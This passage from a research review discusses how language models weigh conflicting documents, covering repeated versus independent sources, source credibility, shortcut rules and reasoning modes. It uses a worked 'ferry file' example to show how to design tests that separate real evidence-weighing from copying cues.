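Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then compared one government agency with social media accounts in three ways. When two different accounts each had their own copy of the table, the average preference shifted 33.9 percentage points towards social media, and every model now favoured it. When one account's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points. When two accounts shared the heading of a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government agency. A second copy of the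 text therefore affected these models much more than a second source did, which is the opposite of what the 80% calculation implies they should do.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually did not restore the original ranking of sources. Training worked better. Training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and also prompting it to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 in conflicts between a government source and an unattributed table. It also weakened the model's preference for the government source, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

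Rewording the copies does not remove the problem. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave models web passages that opposed their initial answers to disputed yes-or-no questions, using either different texts or paraphrases of one text. The paraphrases changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer in 75.6% of cases and the different texts in 63.7%. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 69.8% and 62.9%. But when an answer changed, it took more paraphrases than different texts on average (1.67 against 1.27 for Llama), so each additional paraphrase was not clearly more persuasive than an additional different text. The comparison is also less clean than one with fictional facts, because the models had prior beliefs about these real questions.

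Newer models are better at telling repetition from independent evidence, at least when the documents state each report's source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional cases, such as whether a binder was in the upper or lower cabinet at 14:00. Two sources disagreed, and the text gave their records, with one right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped these records and counted how often the model's choice changed with them. They also varied the time of the events separately from paragraph order, and repeated reports separately from adding new evidence.

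The table shows the change in the models' choices in percentage points for the 300 most tightly controlled cases. In the column for paragraph order, a negative number means the model favoured the report that came later in the text.

| Model | Exchange of records | Time of event | Order of paragraphs | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same evidence | Second speaker, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
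| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |

In all six models, separate evidence shifted the answer more than a repeated report did. This may be partly because each message in the test cases named the original record behind it. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model run with thinking turned off, also distinguished the two clearly, so the progress since the study by Schuster and colleagues is not limited to the most capable models.

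Good reasoning would produce a large effect in the first column. If past records are a guide to the present, the sources err independently and one of the two answers is true, the odds in favour of the better source are (7/8 × 4/8) to (1/8 × 4/8), or 7 to 1. A reader who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore always choose that source, as GPT-6 Sol did. Qwen3.8-27B never changed its answer in response to the records, although it correctly named the better source 99.5% of the time in separate requests. Asking a model which source is more reliable therefore does not show whether reliability affects its answers. Schuster and colleagues similarly found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model asked directly for the more credible source named the opposite of the one it had followed.

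A model that is insensitive to one cue may still be swayed by another. Paragraph order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol's choices, but repeating a report changed them by 23 points, even though the repetition added no information. The model had to choose between two answers without decisive evidence, and a small cue can determine the choice when the answers are nearly tied. The result doesn't show that the model would follow the same cue against a document that settled the matter.

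### Source quality as the answer key

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used source quality to settle conflicts between documents (SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy). In one task, the model read two documents about a fictional subject, one from a reliable source and one from an unreliable source, mixed with irrelevant web pages. For example, an agency's annual budget was $11 billion in an encyclopedia article and $9.5 billion in a piece of fan fiction. The prompt told the model to discard untrustworthy sources, and only the reliable document's figure counted as correct.

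Llama 3.3 70B failed in 18% to 46% of cases, depending on the pair of sources, and GPT-4o in 10% to 34%. The reasoning models did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed in 1% to 7% of cases. The larger o3 failed in 1% to 8%, except when Wikipedia contradicted an unattributed document, when it failed in 28%.

These low error rates show that o3 could usually pick the better of two sources, but not that it judged whether a source was good enough to use. In another task, the model had only one relevant document, from an unreliable source, and the correct response was to decline to answer. o3 repeated the unreliable figure in at least 99% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 37% to 71%. When o3 summarized a reliable and an unreliable document together, 41% to 87% of its summaries included information from the unreliable one.

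The conflict task also doesn't show which cue the models used. An encyclopedia article and a piece of fan fiction differ in both web address and style, so a model could succeed by using either. When Ahdritz and Kleiman used real news articles, whose styles were more alike, GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents to 28.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%, but it answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, which counted as errors. In one of these cases, the articles disagreed about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, and declining to answer seems reasonable. A test could separate the effects of address and style by swapping the addresses and leaving the texts unchanged.

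### Why accuracy cannot identify the rule

A test cannot separate reasoning from copying if the decisive evidence is also the most prominent statement. Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of where the binder was at 14:00 to some of their cases. The six models in the table above answered 96.8% to 100% of these cases correctly. But the record came last, referred to the latest time, was labelled as trusted and stated the answer outright. A model that copied the last value in the text would have scored 100% without weighing the evidence.

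In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) deliberately built an extreme version of this problem. They trained small language models (26 million parameters each) on an artificial language of short statements. Translated into English, a document might state three times that a locker is blue, later state once that it is red, and end with a question about its current colour. Statements about other objects fill the rest of the document. The right answer is always the object's most recent value, but it is also always the rarest, because the old value appears several times and the new one only once. A model can therefore use either rule to answer correctly on every training document, so training does not reward one rule over the other.

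The researchers trained 75 models under 25 different settings, with three runs per setting. Every model answered at least 99.9% of new documents correctly. To find out which rule a model used, they edited documents like this:

1. They recorded how strongly the model favoured "blue" over "red", measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.
2. They kept the earliest "blue" and changed the other two to "red". The document now contained "blue" once and "red" three times.
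3. They left the final statement as it was. The most recent value is still red, so the right answer, its position and the length of the document stay the same. The rarest value, however, is now blue.
4. They measured the logarithm again and subtracted the first value from the second.

The edit leaves fewer copies of "blue", so it should make "blue" more probable if the model favours rare values and less probable if it favours frequent ones. If the model uses only recency, the edit should cause no systematic change. A control edit, which changed the same number of words in statements about an object that the question did not mention, moved the result by no more than 0.015.

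The main edit gave very different results for models with the same accuracy. In one setting, the edit made "blue" more probable in 9.8% of the test documents for the model from one training run, 47.7% for the model from another and 97.7% for the third. Someone who tested only one of these models could have drawn a confident conclusion that did not hold for the others. In 13 of the 25 settings, the three runs differed by more than 30 percentage points. Models trained with more repetition were more sensitive to rarity on average, but this trend did not predict how an individual model would behave.

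Continued training could also change the result. In one run, the share rose from 34% to 86% over 2,000 training steps while accuracy stayed at 100%. The measure tracks a shift in probabilities, so it can change a lot without changing the model's answer. It shows what influences the model, but testers also need to check its answers if they want to know what it will say.

We cannot infer from such small models which cues Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra follow. The small models learned one artificial language in which the latest statement was always the rarest, whereas a large model's training data contain at least some documents in which it is not. They also answered without a reasoning trace in which to compare statements. The results also do not show that two training runs of a frontier model would differ as much.

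If two rules give the same answer on every item of a test, the score cannot show which one a model uses, whatever the model's size. Variation between training runs is also a reason to repeat a test whenever a company updates a model, even if its accuracy has not changed. To learn how one finished model behaves, a tester needs items on which the rules disagree, but does not need to retrain the model.

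### Crossing the cue with the right answer

The ferry file can provide such items. Suppose the annual report always gives 412,000 and the press summary always gives 421,000. The author creates four versions by varying the third route in the table, which determines the right answer, and the order of the two documents, which doesn't affect it.

| Version | Sum of the routes (right answer) | Last total in the file | Model that adds the routes | Model that copies the last total | Model that copies the annual report |
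|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412,000 | 412,000 | 412,000 | 412,000 | 412,000 |
| B | 412,000 | 421,000 | 412,000 | 421,000 | 412,000 |
| C | 421,000 | 421,000 | 421,000 | 421,000 | 412,000 |
| D | 421,000 | 412,000 | 421,000 | 412,000 | 412,000 |

For the order cue, items A and C are aligned because the last total is correct, and B and D are misaligned. A model that adds the routes gets all four right, while a model that follows either copying rule gets two right.

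Versions A and B alone can show whether order affects the answer, but not whether the model worked out the total from the table. The right answer is 412,000 in both, so a model that always copied the annual report would get full marks. An author who saw that order had no effect might mistake this copying for reasoning. The same thing happens if an author changes the table and then "corrects" the annual report to match it, because copying the report still gives the right answer.

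Comparing A with D avoids this. Only the third route differs, giving 125,000 in A and 134,000 in D, while every title, date and position stays the same. A model that ignores the table must give the same answer to both files, so it gets at least one wrong whichever cue it follows, including cues the author has not thought of. The author should therefore count how often the model gets both files right. A model that picked one of the two totals at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

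Changing the table shows whether the model uses the decisive evidence, and changing the cues shows what else affects its answer. The author can make the following edits to version A, one at a time.

| Edit | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| Change the third route from 125,000 to 134,000 | Change to 421,000 |
| Swap the order of the report and the press summary | Stay at 412,000 |
| Swap their titles | Stay at 412,000 |
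| Paste in the press summary twice more | Stay at 412,000 |
| In a separate table of fuel use, change 125,000 litres to 134,000 | Stay at 412,000 |
| Change the note under the route table from "All services" to "Scheduled services only" | Change to "the documents do not settle this" |

The fuel edit is the control. It changes the same digits as the decisive edit to the third route, but in a place irrelevant to the question. If the model's answer changes about as often after the fuel edit as after the decisive one, the model is unstable, and a changed answer is only weak evidence that it used the route table. Repeated runs of the unedited file show how often the answer changes by chance.

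A model that adds the three routes without checking whether they make up the whole business passes the comparison of A with D but fails after the edit to the note. The table then covers only scheduled services and no longer rules out charter passengers, so a model that still answers 412,000 has overlooked that possibility.

Many models will fall between these clear cases. A model might add the routes in most files and copy the last total in the rest, and its scores on aligned and misaligned items can be used to estimate the proportions. Testing whether thinking mode reduces the influence of position requires running the same files with thinking mode on and off.

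### Keeping the other cues still

Changing one cue often changes another. For example, pasting in the press summary again makes the file longer and moves the annual report further from the question. The comparison file should therefore contain an irrelevant document of the same length in place of the added copy.

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, paragraph order shifted Qwen3.5-27B's answers by 41.8 percentage points across all 500 cases. Adding a restatement of the relevant facts before the question reduced this effect to 6.6 points, while adding irrelevant text instead reduced it to 16.0 points. Irrelevant text therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement seen with the restatement. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, irrelevant text made the order effect larger.

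Moving a document can also change its distance from the decisive evidence. If the route table comes first, the total in the second document is closer to it than the total in the third. If the table sits between the annual report and the press summary, and those two documents are equally long, swapping them keeps both distances the same.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With the ten cues in the first table, two settings for each and two versions of the route table, a single item would need 2,048 files. A smaller design gives each item four files, which combine both settings of one cue with both versions of the route table. It sets the other cues at random, so that each favours the right answer half the time across the whole test. Some pairs of cues should still be tested in every combination. In Kurfalı and Östling's results, whether being third in a group helped or hurt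 a statement depended on where the group appeared in the document. An experiment that varied only the order would have missed this.

### Checking the edits

The edited files need the same checks as the original. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes an automatic method in which one model proposes a different answer of the same type, a program replaces the old answer throughout the supporting paragraphs, and a second model must give the right answer for each version. The paper reports that 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from several passages, passed this check. But the edited text can still imply the old answer if a clue to it remains elsewhere.

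This method is also limited as a test of reasoning because it replaces the answer itself, so a model can pass by finding and copying the new answer. In the ferry file, the edit instead changes only one of the numbers the model must add. In every version, both totals appear in other documents, but neither appears in the table.

Human reviewers find faults even in carefully prepared edits. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), GPT-4o helped rewrite evidence so that it supported a different verdict on a claim. Three people reviewed each of 100 examples. The majority accepted the new verdict as consistent with the evidence in 90% of the examples that changed a name and 86% of those that changed the meaning. At that rate, about one edited item in eight would have the wrong answer in the key, and a model that ignored the edit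 might have been right. The people who check the answer key for the ferry file should therefore solve both versions of the table.

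## Running the same model with and without reasoning

The four versions of the ferry file show whether a model uses the route table, but not whether it needs written reasoning to do so. To find out, a tester can give the same model the same files, question and prompt with thinking mode off, then on, and then at each effort level the model offers. If the answers differ more between settings than between repeated runs at one setting, the setting caused the difference.

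Overall accuracy can stay the same even when reasoning changes the model's answers. Suppose a model copies the last total in the file when thinking is off. With thinking on, it might reason that an annual report deserves more trust than a press summary, and copy the report every time. It would score 50% in both modes, although half of its answers would have changed. The tester should therefore compare how often the model gets both A and D right in each mode.

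The tester should also run the model on the route table alone in both modes. If thinking raises accuracy from 70% to 95% on the table alone, and from 60% to 85% on the full file, it has probably made the model better at addition. If accuracy on the table alone was already 100% with thinking off, a gain on the full file comes more from how the model handles the conflict.

### What can spoil the comparison

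Some models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, can't run with reasoning turned off. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's o-series models, which have the same limitation, only at low, medium and high effort. The study turned reasoning off in Claude models, and gave open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 an empty reasoning trace to continue from. These three baselines are not equivalent. A model at low effort still reasons, and a little reasoning may be enough to add three numbers, so equal scores at low and high effort don't show that the model could manage without reasoning. An empty trace may also confuse a model that has learned to write its own.

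A model may not follow the requested effort level closely. In experiments by Gema and colleagues, larger budgets produced longer traces on average, but the correlation was modest. Testers should record how much the model wrote, but group the results by requested effort level. Models tend to write more on hard items, so grouping by length would partly compare hard items with easy ones.

Length limits can also distort the comparison. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, excluded every run that hit a length limit, so that a model would not lose marks for lack of space. For one version of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, this left 7 of the 40 runs in the part of the test about contradictions. If the longest traces come from the hardest items, excluding these runs makes the score for thinking mode too high, and counting them as wrong makes it too low. The best solution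 is to set a limit that the model almost never reaches. Otherwise, testers should report the score both ways.

A difference in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, can look like an effect of reasoning. Suppose a model gives 412,000 a probability of 70% and 421,000 a probability of 30%. At temperature 1 it answers 412,000 about 70% of the time, and at temperature 0 it always does. If the tester uses temperature 0 in one mode and temperature 1 in the other, a 30-point difference may be due to temperature alone. If a provider fixes the temperature when reasoning is on, the tester should use the same value when it is off.

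A model can still reason in its reply when thinking mode is off. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and varied the position of the right option from A to D. When DeepSeek-V4 answered directly with thinking off, its accuracy varied by 8.1 points across these positions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut this to 1.5 points, still with thinking off. The variation also fell for Qwen3-235B, from 12.1 points to 2.7, but rose for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 1.6 to 3.4.

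Some models reason in their replies without being told to. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small thinking models with ordinary instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning traces. On sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, the instruction-tuned models broke the problem into explicit steps in 84% to 92% of their answers, and the thinking models in 87% to 91%. A ferry test therefore needs three conditions: thinking off with a number-only reply, thinking off with a free reply, and thinking on. Comparing the first two shows what a few visible steps contribute, and comparing the last two shows what the trace adds.

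Many published comparisons use two different models. A company may release a thinking model and an instruction-tuned model under nearly the same name, but with separate weights. Besides whether they write a reasoning trace, the two can differ in training data and in how readily they decline to answer.

### When the order of the documents changes

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from a comparison that avoids this last problem. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with thinking on and off on questions that came with 20 documents, of which one contained the answer. They placed that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last, and used 500 questions in each of four languages. Accuracy should not depend on where it stands. Their measure of position bias was

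Δ = highest accuracy at any position − lowest accuracy at any position.

With thinking off, Δ for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.1 percentage points in English, 3.2 in Spanish, 3.8 in Chinese and 6.3 in Arabic. With thinking on, accuracy was almost the same at every position. There was a similar improvement on multiple-choice questions, although DeepSeek-V4 scored lower on them with thinking than without.

For large models, the position of a single relevant document was a minor problem even with thinking off, so thinking had little bias to remove. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, which chance could produce. GPT-5.2, which Li and colleagues ran only with thinking off, had gaps of 1.2 to 2.7 points. The same test on Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, gave gaps of 6.7 to 9.8 points.

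The results for individual questions are more relevant to document conflict. Li and colleagues gave each mode of DeepSeek-V3.2 one point for every position at which it answered correctly, up to five per question. Thinking mode scored higher on 65 questions. They attributed 38.4% of these to the non-thinking mode failing to compare or reconcile conflicting documents and 27.7% to its not citing the most relevant document. They could not explain the remaining 33.9%.

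The 38.4% represents about 25 questions, which the researchers classified after they knew which mode had done better. They do not report how many questions the non-thinking version won. If it won 40, and 20 of those involved conflicting documents, the advantage would almost disappear. The dataset was also not designed to test conflicts. The other 19 documents were selected randomly from the same collection, so any contradictions were accidental, and some may have been differences of scope, like the three dates for Toyota. The 25 questions are a good reason to run the comparison on items with decisive evidence, but they are not a substitute for it.

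### When the premises contradict each other

Islam and colleagues deliberately put contradictions into a logic test with invented words. Each prompt gives a chain of five rules, from "If X0 then X1" to "If X4 then X5". It also states that X0 is true and X2 is false, adds some irrelevant rules, and asks whether X5 is true. The premises are inconsistent because X0 and the rules imply that X2 is true. The model must answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counts as correct. Because the question is about X5, the model has to follow the chain two steps, from X0 to X2, to notice the contradiction.

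All 16 models had open weights, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. Five small instruction-tuned models scored zero in 40 runs each. Of two larger ones, Gemma 3 27B got none of 320 runs right and Mistral Small 3.2 got one. Models trained for reasoning did better, but none was reliable. GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Llama both got 72.5% of runs right, Qwen3.5-9B got 42.5%, and a reasoning version of Gemma 4 12B got only 7.5%.

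The prompt may explain part of this gap. It instructs the model to answer from the rules alone but doesn't specify that "Indeterminate" covers contradictions. A model could reasonably take "Indeterminate" to mean that the rules don't settle the question, whereas here a chain of valid steps leads to "True". In classical logic, inconsistent premises imply every statement, so "True" is also formally defensible. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may reflect how a model interprets the three labels.

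The rest of their test makes it hard to rule this out. In the other two parts, one with longer chains and one with more irrelevant rules, the right answer was always "True". A program that always printed "True" would score 100% on those parts and 0% on contradictions, and the instruction-tuned models scored close to that. The test needs consistent items where the right answer is "False" or "Indeterminate", and a second prompt that explains how to answer when there is a contradiction. If the instruction-tuned models then scored well, the problem was the label. If they still answered "True", they probably hadn't noticed the contradiction.

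The study also compares different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of a reasoning trace. Two pairs of models come closest to doing so. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 12B got 0 of 40 runs right and the reasoning version got 3, a difference that could be chance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 0 of 40, while DeepSeek's Llama-based model of the same size got 29. If writing a trace were enough, the two pairs should have shown similar gains. The gains seem to depend more on what a model has learned to do in its trace, including how readily it abstains.

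Reasoning nearly removed the effect of order for DeepSeek-V3.2, but not for the DeepSeek model built on Llama, which detected the contradiction in 90% of runs when it came after the rules and 55% when it came before them. Two other reasoning models did better when the contradiction came first. These percentages are rough because each position had only 20 runs, but they give no reason to assume that every reasoning model is unaffected by order.

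### When thinking changes which source a model trusts

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested how models handle contradictions between sources, and ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning. Each question in their ConflictQA dataset comes with ordinary text and short facts from a knowledge graph, such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". The researchers made the graph facts wrong in half of the conflict items and the text wrong in the other half. They also separated questions that either source could answer alone from questions that needed both. The prompt warned that the material might be inconsistent.

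The table gives the percentage of DeepSeek-V3.2's replies that exactly matched the right answer.

| Question | Wrong source | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | Graph facts | 30.3 | 33.2 |
| Either source is enough | Text | 53.4 | 40.2 |
| Both sources are needed | Graph facts | 26.7 | 37.0 |
| Both sources are needed | Text | 51.9 | 39.3 |

Thinking improved accuracy when the graph was wrong and reduced it when the text was wrong. Averaged over the two kinds of error, it reduced accuracy from 41.9% to 36.7% when either source was enough to answer, and from 39.3% to 38.1% when both were needed. This resembles the ferry model that stops copying one document and starts copying another. Zhao and colleagues read the step-by-step answers of models misled by false text and found that the models often justified their choice by citing the text's detailed context.

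A test therefore needs errors in both sources and items without a conflict. When the two sources agreed and either was enough to answer the question, thinking lowered exact matches from 86.4% to 79.3%, so conflict may not explain all of the loss in the second row of the table.

In the researchers' published example, the graph has Nixon dying in New York City and the text has him dying in Los Angeles. Nothing in the documents shows which is right, so a model must remember the fact or guess. The best reply gives both places and says that the sources disagree. Exact match scores that reply as zero, but F1 gives it partial credit. If a question has one right answer and the reply gives it along with a wrong one, half of what the reply gives is right and nothing is missing, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 67%. On questions where either source was enough, DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 was about 13 points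 above its exact-match score with thinking off and 21 to 23 points above it with thinking on. The model therefore probably gave both answers more often with thinking on, and some of its apparent errors in that mode may have been the most sensible replies available.

The order of the sources mattered less with thinking on, which agrees with the results of Li and colleagues. When the graph facts were wrong, swapping the two sources changed DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 by 7.7 points with thinking off and 4.2 with thinking on. When the text was wrong, the changes were 3.3 and 1.5 points, respectively. Turning thinking on can thus make a model less sensitive to one cue and more sensitive to another, so a smaller order effect is not enough to show that the model weighs evidence better.

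### Telling a model how to reason

Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the preference for one source with a two-stage prompt called XoT. In the first stage, the model lists every answer that the material supports and briefly explains each, without judging which is right. In the second, it compares the explanations and chooses an answer. Writing down the alternative first might help a model that otherwise commits to an answer too early.

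The prompt mostly evened out the two kinds of error. Where either source was enough, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode went from 33.2% accuracy with wrong graph facts and 40.2% with wrong text to 36.5% with each, so its average hardly changed. Where both sources were needed, its average rose from 38.1% to 43.1%. GPT-4o improved from 39.6% to 42.5% where either source was enough and from 39.1% to 44.7% where both were needed. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 45.3% to 39.3% where either source was enough and stayed at about 43% where both were needed.

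In the first stage, the model is instructed not to state in its explanations which source supports which answer. This can stop it from favouring text merely because it is text. But if one source were better, such as a complete route table compared with a press summary, the second stage would lose information it needs. The prompt may therefore help most when the documents cannot settle the conflict, so it should be tested on conflicts they can settle.

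*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested memory conflicts in which models had a reason to prefer one answer. It used facts that tend to change, such as a baseball player's team, and facts that don't, such as a birthplace. A model should accept a new team given in a document from after its training ended, but should distrust a document that gives a new birthplace. The researchers ran six open-weight reasoning models with three prompts: a standard one, one that added today's date and the end date of the model's training data, and one that also told the model to consider whether the answer changes over time. Another model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each trace used such reasoning.

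These are the results for facts that had changed in 2025, when the document was correct.

| Model | Traces that reason about change, standard prompt (%) | Same, with the instruction (%) | Right answers, standard prompt (%) | Right answers, dates only (%) | Right answers, with the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.0 | 60.6 | 63.7 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.9 | 27.8 | 51.5 | 63.8 | 71.6 |
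| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 27.6 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 28.0 | 33.2 | 68.0 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 34.7 | 35.6 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.6 | 23.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 79.5 |

Every model's output mentioned change more often, but accuracy did not always improve. For the last model in the table, mentions of change became nine times as frequent and accuracy fell. Four models became more accurate, and for each of them the dates alone account for at least half of the gain. Testing whether an instruction to reason helps therefore requires comparing it with a prompt that supplies the same facts without the instruction.

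When the document was false about a birthplace or another stable fact, the instruction made almost no difference to accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly in 33.6% of cases with the standard prompt and 33.9% with the instruction. Wallat and colleagues conclude that what models write about change is poorly connected to what they answer. Their figures for stable facts also support a simpler explanation, that the instruction barely altered the reasoning through which it was supposed to alter the answer. Even with the instruction, at most 9.3% of the traces used the idea that a fact could or could not change. A sample of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on stable facts fits their conclusion better. The model considered whether the fact could change in 79.0% of them but used the point to settle the conflict in only 3.5%.

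Nyandwi and colleagues found a similar mismatch on ordinary test questions without document conflicts. Across benchmarks, thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for similar models without thinking training, and expressed doubt much more often. But when language models expressed doubt, their answers were 13.9 points less likely to be right than when they didn't. Hard questions produce both doubt and errors, so this doesn't mean that doubt causes errors. When they sampled the same mathematics problem eight times from a thinking version of Qwen3-4B, doubt made no difference to accuracy, and answers with self-correction were right 27 points more often. In a conflict test, remarks in the trace such as "wait, these two figures disagree" are worth recording, but they are a poor substitute for checking whether the answer changes with the route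 table.

### Longer reasoning with distracting text

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema and colleagues wrote very easy questions with irrelevant material in the middle. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with up to five statements about probabilities or pieces of program code, and end by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with thinking off. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code.

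In one set of runs, the researchers asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they set no amount, collected five replies to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% for its shortest replies to 30% for its longest, but no such drop appeared when the researchers set the amount. The model may have produced longer replies when its reasoning had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell with longer reasoning in both sets, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself caused errors. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with the probability statements, and with the code it became more accurate at higher effort levels.

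In the traces, the reasoning often turned to the distracting material, then to the simple answer, and then back to the distracting material. Gema and colleagues note that the models tried to use everything in the prompt, which can help. In their questions it could only do harm, because the middle of the prompt never affected the correct answer. The ferry file has details that do matter, such as the note saying whether the table covers all services. A fair test of effort levels therefore needs some files where an extra paragraph changes the answer and others where a paragraph of the same length doesn't. If higher effort helps on the first kind and hurts on the second, the best setting depends on how much irrelevant material the real documents contain.

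Distracting text that resembles the question does more damage. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such passages for 11 existing tests and removed any that helped with the answer. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, adding one of these passages cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.3% to 37.4%. On SealQA, which pairs questions with search results, its accuracy fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. GPT-OSS-120B lost less than Gemini on MuSiQue (85.0% to 64.3%) but much more on SealQA (60.4% to 37.6%).

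All seven models in that experiment were reasoning models, so it shows that a trace doesn't protect them, but not whether they would have done better or worse without one. Longer traces also went with lower accuracy when distracting text was present, but as with DeepSeek R1, an item that confuses the model could cause both the longer trace and the lower accuracy. Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they ran the same model, Qwen3-8B, with and without longer thinking. It did worse with longer thinking when the prompt contained the facts for 500 questions.

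These results come from models that their makers have since replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, gained less than one point from reasoning when Chan and colleagues asked it to explain apparent contradictions. For current models, it would be useful to plot accuracy against reasoning effort separately for each kind of ferry item, because in a single average, a gain on misaligned items could be offset by a loss on long files.

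### Training a model to reason about conflicts

Instead of changing the prompt, researchers can reward a model for reasoning well. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KCR*, did this with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers and adjusts its weights towards those that earn a higher reward. KCR stands for Knowledge Conflict Reasoning. The model reads a question and two long passages that support different answers, writes its reasoning, and chooses. The training works as follows:

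1. Another language model reduces each passage to chains of linked facts, for example from a person to an employer to a city.
2. A "logic score" measures how much the meaning shifts from one sentence or chain to the next.
3. The model earns a reward if the logic score of its own reasoning is closer to that of the correct passage than to that of the wrong one.
4. It earns another reward if its reasoning and its answer both resemble the same passage, whichever one that is. This discourages it from arguing for one side and then choosing the other.
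5. It also earns the usual reward for a right answer.

For a text R made up of sentences or chains with meanings D_0, D_1 and so on, the logic score is

l(R) = Σ JS(D_i, D_{i+1}),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Each distribution comes from the numbers with which a language model represents the sentence. The formula measures how smoothly a text moves from point to point, which is not the same as whether its argument is valid. A false account can read very smoothly. And because the score is a sum, a longer text tends to have a higher one.

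Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about people, places and works from 48.5% to 72.2%, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 49.6% to 60.7%. On yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 59.2% to 62.4%, a gain of only about four questions out of roughly 125, and its exact-match score fell slightly. Qwen2.5-14B did worse than the 7B version on the first set, partly because it often replied in other languages and the scoring was designed for English answers.

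The passages came from Xie and colleagues' dataset, which is also called ConflictQA but is unrelated to Zhao and colleagues' dataset. Language models wrote the passages, and Zheng and colleagues trained and tested their model on different questions from the same collection. The model may have learned to weigh arguments. It may also have learned to recognize signs of an invented passage, which would help on this test but not on a contract or a medical file. Both lead to the right answer, so the rewards are the same in either case.

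A related method gave a smaller gain. *Lost in the Noise* trained Qwen3-4B on prompts with distracting text and rewarded the model both for correct answers and for picking out the useful material. On passages that resembled the question, its average score over the 11 tests was 24.6 before training, 31.5 with a reward for correct answers alone and 33.4 with both rewards. On the three test sets with several documents, the extra reward raised the score by four to five points on two and lowered it by two points on MuSiQue. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice with distracting text, and only a little from rewarding the reasoning.

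Training changes the weights, so comparing a model before and after training does not isolate the effect of switching thinking on and off. To separate the two effects, a tester would run the original and the trained model, each with and without a written trace, on the A and D versions of new ferry files. If the trained model gets both versions right even when it is allowed to reply only with a number, the training has improved how it uses the documents, and the trace is not essential. If it succeeds only when it writes a trace, the steps in the trace probably contribute to the answer.

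## Asking for an answer and asking for a check

If the route table is deleted from the ferry item, nothing in the file shows whether 412,000 or 421,000 is right. A tester can then ask two questions about the file, "How many passengers did the company carry in 2025?" and "Do these documents contradict each other?" A model that answers "421,000" to the first may well answer "yes" to the second.

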